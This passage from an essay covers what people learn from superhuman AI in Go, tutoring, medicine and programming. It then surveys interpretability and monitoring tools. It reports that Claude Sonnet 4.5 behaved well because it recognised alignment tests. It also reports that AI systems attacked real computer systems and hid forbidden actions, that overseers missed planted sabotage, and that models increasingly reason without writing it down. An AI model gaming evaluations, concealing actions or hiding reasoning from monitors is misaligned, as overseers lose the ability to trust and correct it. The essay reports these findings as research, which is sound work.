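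A more recent study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they also took up part of the programs' style. It measured how far the fights in different parts of the board depended on one another. The researchers had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together. From many such changes they built a table of connections. They used the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that shows how strongly a disturbance can spread through a network, as their measure of "strategic tension".

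Tension in professional games rose sharply between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high. Modern professionals leave more fights unresolved at once, as the programs do. General improvement would not explain the rise, because among ordinary players tension falls as skill increases. Beginners create a lot of tension by constantly fighting at close quarters.

AI may not explain the whole change either, because tension began to rise around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first Go programs to use modern search methods had appeared shortly before, but these were still much weaker than professionals, who had little to learn from them.

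### Who gained, and whether play became more alike

*Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of professional Go moves rose by about half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. In shogi, or Japanese chess, *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* found that AI narrowed the differences in natural ability between professionals of the same age. But performance across the whole profession split into a stronger and a weaker group, and the results suggest that AI led some players to retire earlier. Experts can therefore improve on average even when many of them do not keep up.

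If everyone learns from the same few programs, they may also start to play alike. Sixty per cent of the chess experts surveyed in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players who had received more AI feedback used a narrower range of openings as a group, apparently because many had specialised in the same ones.

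The longest record of Go games suggests other causes as well. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in opening moves. Openings have recently become less diverse, but meanwhile many small circles of players have merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that diversity peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before superhuman AI.

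This is compatible with the rise in novelty. A player who abandons a traditional opening is doing something new, but if hundreds of others switch to the same replacement, the game as a whole becomes less varied. Such convergence can do harm because the programs are sometimes wrong. Cerioli and colleagues note that certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead neural networks like KataGo. People who have all learned from one program are less likely to notice its mistakes, so they may become worse at judging it even as they gain knowledge.

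### Findings read out of models in medicine

In chess and Go, a stronger program can check a student's answers within seconds, but in medicine, researchers need separate evidence to tell whether a finding they read out of a model is true.

Goodfire's finding that the length of DNA fragments in blood may indicate Alzheimer's disease has passed one small test of this kind. Confirming it will require larger groups of people whose blood samples were all collected and stored in the same way.

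Research on antibiotics has gone further by testing cause and effect, whereas the Alzheimer's result is still a correlation. In 2023 a team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that it had trained neural networks on laboratory tests of about 39,000 compounds to predict which would stop the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. For promising molecules, the team then varied the networks' inputs to find which part of the structure accounted for the prediction, a method that did not depend on reading the networks' activations. This led to a class of compounds that chemists could recognise and test. One of them reduced drug-resistant infections in mice, though results in mice may not hold in patients.

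In both cases the finding fitted ideas scientists already had, such as fragment length and molecular structure. These successes show that a model can direct experts to something they had overlooked. They are weaker evidence that people could absorb a concept as foreign to biology as some of AlphaZero's were to chess, which would also be much harder to recognise.

Some useful results may never become human knowledge in this sense. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists use its predictions to decide which experiments are worth doing, and they can check a predicted shape in the laboratory, but they have not learned to make these predictions themselves. Vold thinks people can build on such results even when they cannot reproduce the reasoning. That would help them make discoveries, but they would still need the program.

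### The gap that remains

Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017 and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, beat that one 89–11 a few months later. A stronger program therefore existed before professionals had learned much from the one that beat Ke.

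Nearly a decade of study has not closed the gap. Cerioli and colleagues compared professional Go games played since 2016 with games between computer programs, counting a move as an error if it lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. While the outcome was still open, humans made errors on 4.4 per cent of moves and the programs on 2.1 per cent. The programs had entered open tournaments and ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so the gap between humans and the best programs is probably wider. Using KataGo to identify errors may exaggerate the gap somewhat, since it may favour the moves of similarly designed programs.

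Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to between 5 and 10 per cent in the middle of the game and approached 15 per cent near the end, while the programs' rate stayed low. Fatigue and time pressure may account for some of this rise, but it would also fit if people had learned the programs' ideas without learning to calculate as well as they do. Modern professionals take on more complicated positions than their predecessors, and still cannot handle them as well as a machine.

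Go is also unusually well suited to learning from AI. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and professionals can spend their whole careers studying it with an AI that evaluates any move immediately. A biologist learning from a model may wait years to find out whether an idea was right. The results from Go are therefore closer to the best experts can hope for than to what they should expect in most fields.

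In one cheating case, a player gained far more from using a program directly than professionals had gained from studying with such programs. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online tournament match. Shin and colleagues found that the player's average loss per move over the first 50 moves was 1.02 percentage points, compared with 2.35 in 51 other matches, an improvement of 1.33 points. Access to open-source programs for study had improved Korean professionals' moves by 0.28 points. This is only one match, but the difference is large, and outside games there is usually no rule against using the program.

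## Whether people who use AI learn from it or come to depend on it

Chess and Go professionals study programs to learn from them. Most other people use AI to finish a task, and any learning is a side effect. AI can still give students extra practice and faster feedback. A student stuck on an equation can get a hint immediately, solve the problem and check the answer at once, whereas a teacher might take a week to return the homework. But the student can also ask for the whole solution and copy it, skipping the effort that would have built the skill.

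Homework may look the same whether a student learned from AI or depended on it. Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in what they have learned, because AI complemented one person's practice and replaced the other's. Only a test without AI shows the difference. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter on AI in higher education, reports that a study of 26,811 students and an analysis of 500,000 grades at Berkeley both found a gap between homework scores and exam performance in courses exposed to AI.

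### Hints and answers

Bastani and colleagues compared the two kinds of help in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and published the results in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. They practised, then sat an exam without help. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' advice and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave students hints instead of answers.

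| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with GPT Base did better in practice but then worse on their own, apparently because they had relied on it for answers. GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented this harm, but the students who used it had no clear advantage in the exam, even though they had done more than twice as well in practice. The sessions covered only about 15 per cent of the semester's material, and the model was an early one.

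Restrictions do not always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor as well, or with an AI tutor that they could use only after reading by themselves. Access to a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and unrestricted access beat restricted access by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, which lets researchers compare results from different tests:

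effect = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation

A student in the middle of the group who gained 0.23 standard deviations would overtake about 9 per cent of the others.

Whether people learn from AI may depend on which work it does for them. Withholding a solution makes students work it out themselves, but making them read alone first may only delay their questions. In another randomized experiment, Reyes found that students learned more with AI, partly because they spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information.

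### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* covers 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, half of which used the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* covers pupils in Tennessee who used the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI study assistant to their courses (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

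| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in 12 schools | Low scorers in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Use of the AI | About 15 hours on average | Typical student sent messages on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Direct solutions | 2% of the AI's messages | Withheld | Given by default |
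| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google was evaluating its own product, Gemini, but an outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used it.

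In Tennessee the effect reached 0.14 standard deviations for students who stayed in the programme for a full year, which was no more than Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student used it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

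The Maryland result is harder to believe. It comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses the loss was 0.29, which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that so large an effect could hardly come from a tool that so few students used. If the 15 per cent who opened the assistant accounted for the whole average loss of 0.29, each would have lost about

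0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent, though 40 per cent of users had only one session. Each group had only 15 instructors, so chance differences between them may explain some of the result. Participation in online course activities also fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which suggests that something else differed between the classes. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost says that "we don't have clear findings from the study". The trial does show that students may make little use of a tutor if a university only makes it available.

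### What separated the tutors that worked

Both tutors withheld answers, so that cannot explain why Sierra Leone did better than Tennessee. The larger difference was who started the conversation. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the lesson's aims and prepared the opening questions. Pairs of students then worked through the questions with Gemini, and the class discussed the results. In Tennessee, students had the tutor in front of them every day but had to decide for themselves to ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student but "most students don't use it that way".

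Factors other than AI may explain part of the difference. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so extra help probably adds more there than in Tennessee, where the comparison groups had small-group teaching and other mathematics software. The Gemini lessons also introduced computers and a new routine of pair work and discussion, and the trial cannot separate their effects from the tutor's.

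More time with a tutor does not guarantee more learning either. *Access is Not Enough* reports two trials on an AI reading platform in which nearly half of the children left to use it independently never did, and the rest averaged only two to five minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low report that human helpers on such a platform increased use without improving achievement. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) required some students to practise until they got three answers in a row right. This requirement alone did little for later test scores. Results were most encouraging when students also had an AI tutor to help with their mistakes, though the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised.

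*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) provides better evidence for the role of teachers. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, with technical support, and their students learned more. The result may not apply to instructors who are less willing to build their own tools. Teachers can also rely on AI for work they should do themselves. In a trial described in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, teachers received an AI assistant for their own work. Their students became less motivated, and those with weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams.

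AI tutors already seem to teach well enough. *StudentBench* (2026) invited students from all subjects and randomly assigned the volunteers to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam. Because these students had volunteered for a session, the study avoided the main obstacle found in Tennessee and Maryland. In Sierra Leone, students who began with stronger mathematics also gained more. AI tutoring may therefore help motivated people keep pace in knowledge but do little for most others.

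### Doctors with the AI switched off

For experts, the danger is losing a skill they already have. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

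In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) counts this as only a warning sign because the study compared two periods without a control group. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. But a mechanism is plausible, because doctors in an eye-tracking study moved their eyes less when the software was on.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least five millimetres across:

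| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on but did not clearly keep the gain, so the software improved their results without teaching them much. The figures are too uncertain to rule out a small lasting loss, such as a fall to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors.

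Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors examined some patients without AI while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That is reassuring for a clinic whose software breaks down for a month, but less so for oversight, because people who supervise AI will usually still be working with it.

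People who use AI must also notice when it is wrong. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy in reading scans fell sharply when the AI made a false suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. In a trial on written cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74, while the model alone scored 92. The doctors who had GPT-4 must therefore often have failed to benefit when it was right. Doctors in these studies had trouble knowing both when to overrule the AI and when to defer to it.

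### Programmers and code they did not write

Programmers can now accept long stretches of AI-written code without working through it. In a randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to do tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave some of them an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write everything, though they may have been keener to learn in the first place.

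In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers using AI reported that they learned fewer new programming languages, or learned them more superficially, but got better at designing software and directing AI agents. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that developers who did not fully check AI-written code tended to lose their understanding of it, and that senior developers were not always skilled at working with AI. It also found that agreeing on conventions for how code should look is a partial remedy, because it helps team members follow code that none of them wrote.

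Other developers feel that AI has extended what they can do. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37 per cent of the answers described work the developer could not have done before, and many developers said they had learned new skills along the way. But someone new to a kind of work is poorly placed to judge whether the AI did it well. Choudhuri concludes that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the missing judgment. All three surveys rely on people's own accounts, and the Turkish students show that good performance with AI can be a misleading sign of learning.

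### Training the people who will judge AI

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. A senior programmer may recognise a dangerous shortcut because they once spent a night repairing the damage from one. Juniors have usually gained this experience on simple tasks, which are also the easiest to hand to AI. An employer that gives these tasks to AI saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experienced people appears years later and may affect a different employer. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) examines an early case, Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors in open-source software projects. It argues that AI is disrupting this route into the field and making mentors more important.

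The same problem can arise where AI clearly benefits the public. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found per 1,000 women screened from 5.0 to 6.4 and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. But if trainees also read 44 per cent fewer scans, they would need almost 80 per cent longer to see as many as before. Hospitals could make up the difference with archived scans, though someone would have to set aside time for it.

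Most of today's experts trained before AI could do much of their work, so tests of how well they oversee AI may overstate how well their successors could. This matters more if AI overtakes people later. If superintelligence arrives within two or three years, as Irving thinks most likely, nearly everyone who could oversee it has already trained, and the main danger is that they fall out of practice. If full automation comes around 2040, Erdil's middle estimate, many of the overseers will be people who are in school now.

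### Which skills people can afford to lose

Defenders of AI can reply that people have lost many skills without much harm. Few programmers today can read machine code, the instructions a processor runs, because compilers have reliably translated ordinary code into it for decades. Programmers used the time they saved to build larger software. By the same reasoning, a doctor's unaided detection rate matters little to patients if the AI is always available and detects more than the doctor would alone.

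The comparison works only where people have another way to notice a failure. Compilers generally produce the same output from the same input, so a programmer who finds a fault can reproduce and report it. Proof assistants check formal proofs with similar dependability. But when Engels and colleagues tested AI overseers on checking code for sabotage, the overseers usually missed planted flaws if the AI they were checking was much more capable than they were, so human skill at finding such flaws is still worth keeping.

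Schools and employers can protect the skills they need by testing people without AI. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a university probability course that replaced graded homework with weekly small-group tutorials for some students in spring 2026. These students still handed in written work, but their marks depended on the tutorials, and the study reports that they learned more. Yao reaches a similar conclusion from the records of 10,419 programmers on Codeforces, a website for practice and contests, inferring who used AI from signs such as more correct first attempts and fewer quick corrections. The patterns suggest that qualifying tests without AI admit people who used AI to support their practice and exclude those who used it as a substitute for practice. Yao could not observe AI use directly, so some of those signs may just reflect better programmers.

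Aviation has dealt for years with the risk that people lose skills by relying on automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover a plane in trouble. Pilots also have to pass regular tests, many of them in simulators that can reproduce rare emergencies. This practice takes time and money, and airlines accept it partly because crashes are conspicuous and regulators insist. A software company competing on speed has much less reason to make its programmers work without AI.

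## Whether inspecting a model's internals can keep up with its abilities

People who can no longer do a job may struggle to judge an AI that does it, but they could still examine how the AI reached its answer. This will keep working only if researchers get better at understanding models' internals about as fast as the models improve. Olah made a prediction about this when he described his hopes for microscope AI.

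### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* includes a graph that predicts how easy models will be to understand as they become more capable. The line starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. If a formula for predicting house prices adds £3,000 for every extra square metre, that number shows exactly how size affects the prediction. The line then dips for moderately capable models, which lack the capacity for clear concepts, rises as models approach human level, and falls again as their concepts become alien to humans.

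Olah's evidence for the climb came from image classifiers such as InceptionV1, whose concepts were clearer than those of the weaker AlexNet. In a review posted below the essay, Filan doubted this was enough. Researchers may see that part of a network responds to dogs without knowing how the network builds that response. Clear concepts can also be hard to recover. People understand their own concepts easily, but neuroscientists cannot identify them from the brain's wiring.

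In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, examined individual neurons, the units that each produce one activation. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. Results were similar in models with trillions of weights.

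These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata's results support Olah's optimism about stronger models but not his explanation of the dip. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the design raised the share to 99 to 100 per cent, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but remained readable. The early confusion may therefore have come more from design faults and poor tools than from a lack of capacity.

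testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's research but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to models whose designs companies keep secret. Those include the most capable models. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also only a first step, because a model's behaviour depends on how billions of such responses combine.

There is less evidence about the alien end of the curve. When a reader asked Olah in 2019 where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, he could offer only "wild speculation" that the program had concepts human players lacked but could learn with effort. The later experiment in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concept vectors supports this, but only for a few concepts in chess. A language model may not have a single place on the curve, since it can be superhuman at proving theorems and mediocre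 at running a shop. Researchers who can understand the concepts it uses to run a shop might still be unable to understand those it uses to prove theorems.

### Separating mixed-up concepts

Most researchers have assumed that they cannot interpret neurons directly. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), recounts that when Anthropic began studying language models, a few neurons made sense but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each one its own direction across many neurons.

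Suppose two neurons must represent dogs, cars and taxes. The network could use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for taxes. If a text is about only one of these, the two activations show which. If it is about both dogs and cars, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept registers at only half strength. The scheme works well as long as few concepts are active at once.

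A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. Its input is a list of activations *a*, which researchers record while the model processes a large amount of text. It turns them into a much longer list *f*, with one number for each possible concept, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

*f* = max(0, *Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Df* + *d*

Here *E*, *D*, *b* and *d* contain learned numbers, and *â* is the rebuilt version of *a*. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

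‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many concepts at once, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. Each column of *D* is a concept vector, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million concept vectors in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

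Researchers can test a label by changing the concept's strength and watching what the model does. When Anthropic amplified the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. Changing a vector does not always alter behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* that a concept's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will.

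In 2019 Gabriel Goh, then Olah's colleague at OpenAI, proposed a stricter test, which is whether a readable version of a network can replace the original with no loss of accuracy. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that when researchers replaced the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The part the autoencoders missed clearly affects the model's predictions, and it could include a dangerous plan.

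### Tracing a single answer

A list of concepts does not show how the model uses them. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method meant to reconstruct the steps behind one response. Researchers give the model a prompt and record which concepts are active at each layer. They calculate how strongly each concept contributes to later ones, discard the weak links, and draw the rest as a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.

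Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can test a diagram of these steps by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model. If the diagram is right, the answer should change to Sacramento. They can also try the diagramming method on a calculation they already understand, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does.

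Each diagram covers only one prompt, and any errors in the concept vectors carry over into it. By 2025 Anthropic's researchers had found a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, but Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is quicker to use. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, showing how much each output number would change if each input number rose slightly. Researchers calculate such tables at a large number of positions in many texts, from the activations at one layer to the model's later output, and average them:

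*J* = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *Jₙ*) / *n*

They can then take the activations *a* from that layer in a new text and multiply them by *J*. The result shows which words the activations make the model more likely to produce, whether or not it produces them. For the question about Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas" at a middle layer, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic reports finding a kind of workspace in Claude that holds ideas that do not appear in what the model writes.

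A plain average gives every position equal weight, including some with very noisy rates of change. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into groups, fits a separate Jacobian to each and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly remove groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

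Such tests work best when researchers know what the intermediate step should be, as in the Dallas problem, and are less informative about problems no human could solve. The lens's readings are also limited to words or parts of words, so if a model uses a concept that has no name, researchers would see only a few loosely related terms.

### Probes that look for one thing

Sometimes researchers want to know only whether a model is, say, lying. They can then train a probe, a simple formula that looks for one property in the activations. They collect examples of honest and dishonest statements, record the model's activations for each, and find weights *w* and a number *b* that best separate the two groups:

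*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *a* + *b*))

The probe takes a new set of activations *a* and outputs *p*, the estimated probability that the statement is dishonest. Probes need so little arithmetic that a developer can run them on everything a model does.

A probe has to be tested on cases unlike its training examples. If all the lies in the training set were short, for example, the probe may have learned to detect short answers. Probes for deception are especially hard to check because researchers have few examples of models deceiving people on their own initiative, and mostly have to instruct or train models to lie. *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough?*, a LessWrong post, reports that probes performed well in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on models that deliberately do badly in tests, while a monitor that saw only the models' behaviour did worse as the tasks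 got harder. The post adds that the probes also did worse in later experiments with larger models and harder tasks.

Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a probe catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be true.

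### Turning activations into sentences

The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language. Activation oracles, introduced in December 2025, are language models that Anthropic trained to answer questions about their own activations. A researcher supplies the activations and a question, such as whether they encode the information that the model is being tested, and gets a written answer.

Natural language autoencoders translate a model's activations into readable text without needing a question about them. Anthropic trained Claude to do this with its own activations. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed form, which here is a passage of English. If the activations can be rebuilt accurately from the passage, the passage must contain most of the information in them.

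That does not guarantee that a person will understand the passage. Gemma used "lack" to mean something like "brief", and a translator could also use words that help rebuild the activations but mislead people. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, also objects that the translator can make up the thoughts it reports, and that researchers cannot trace parts of the text to parts of the activations. A sparse autoencoder at least gives them a specific vector to alter.

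Researchers can check a translation by changing the activations it supposedly describes, or by hiding a known fact in a model and seeing whether the translation mentions it. But a fluent paragraph is easier to believe than a list of numbers, so people may feel less need to check.

### From full explanation to practical use

Amodei hoped in 2025 that these tools would develop into something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly that researchers would achieve this within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls that might give democracies a lead of a year or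 two, some of which they could use to work on interpretability. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that over the previous year it had given up its ambition of fully reverse-engineering neural networks (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, making them more accurate without knowing how accurate they needed to be.

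Autoencoders gave disappointing results on practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues expected a probe built from an autoencoder's concepts to handle unfamiliar cases better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model. They were still good for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool.

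The team now starts from a task with a measurable result, and recommends trying the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. In the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Researchers found a vector *v* for being under evaluation and subtracted it from the activations as the model worked:

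*a*′ = *a* − *sv*

where *s* sets the strength of the change. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the change only partly removed the model's awareness of the test. But the original result of zero was clearly misleading, and researchers discovered this without a full account of how the model worked. In a talk, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, noted that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

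Nanda, one of the founders of the field, also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that its most ambitious vision is probably dead. Some researchers regret the change. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so a field that demands early practical results may miss its most important discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers will keep methods because they beat alternatives that need fewer resources at some task, whether or not the methods help anyone understand a model. Nanda and his colleagues do not rule out that the more ambitious approach could succeed, and Cammarata's later results give it some new support.

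Anthropic announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to work mainly towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well.

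Lindsey's other reasons have more to do with the models than with the tools. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. The team also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and to predict how training will affect later models. Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may soon learn less from reading what they write.

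Tools that translate activations now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. With 2027 only weeks away, this is well short of the goal Amodei described.

Both teams have in effect accepted knowing less about AI so that they can judge it better. A monitor can catch a particular fault even if researchers understand little else about the model. But the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the model has no serious faults, since it may have some that nobody built a detector for.

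### Reasoning that models do not write down

Supervisors have so far relied heavily on the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called it a new but fragile opportunity. They recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intended to misbehave, and asked developers to consider whether their development choices would make monitoring harder.

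AISI measures how much models can do without written reasoning by having them solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

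A model that can reason internally won't necessarily do so. Models still write out long chains of thought, and a project lasting days probably needs written notes. But until recently, a model that wanted to do something difficult and harmful had little choice but to write its reasoning where a monitor could read it. As models become able to do more of that reasoning internally, a harmless-looking chain of thought becomes weaker evidence that a model isn't planning harm.

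OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for the causes. They found that unwritten reasoning improves with some changes in a model's design and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gives to the correct next word)

"Typical" here means the geometric average. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Reducing perplexity is the main purpose of the first stage of training, so when developers succeed at that stage they also improve unwritten reasoning, even if they don't intend to.

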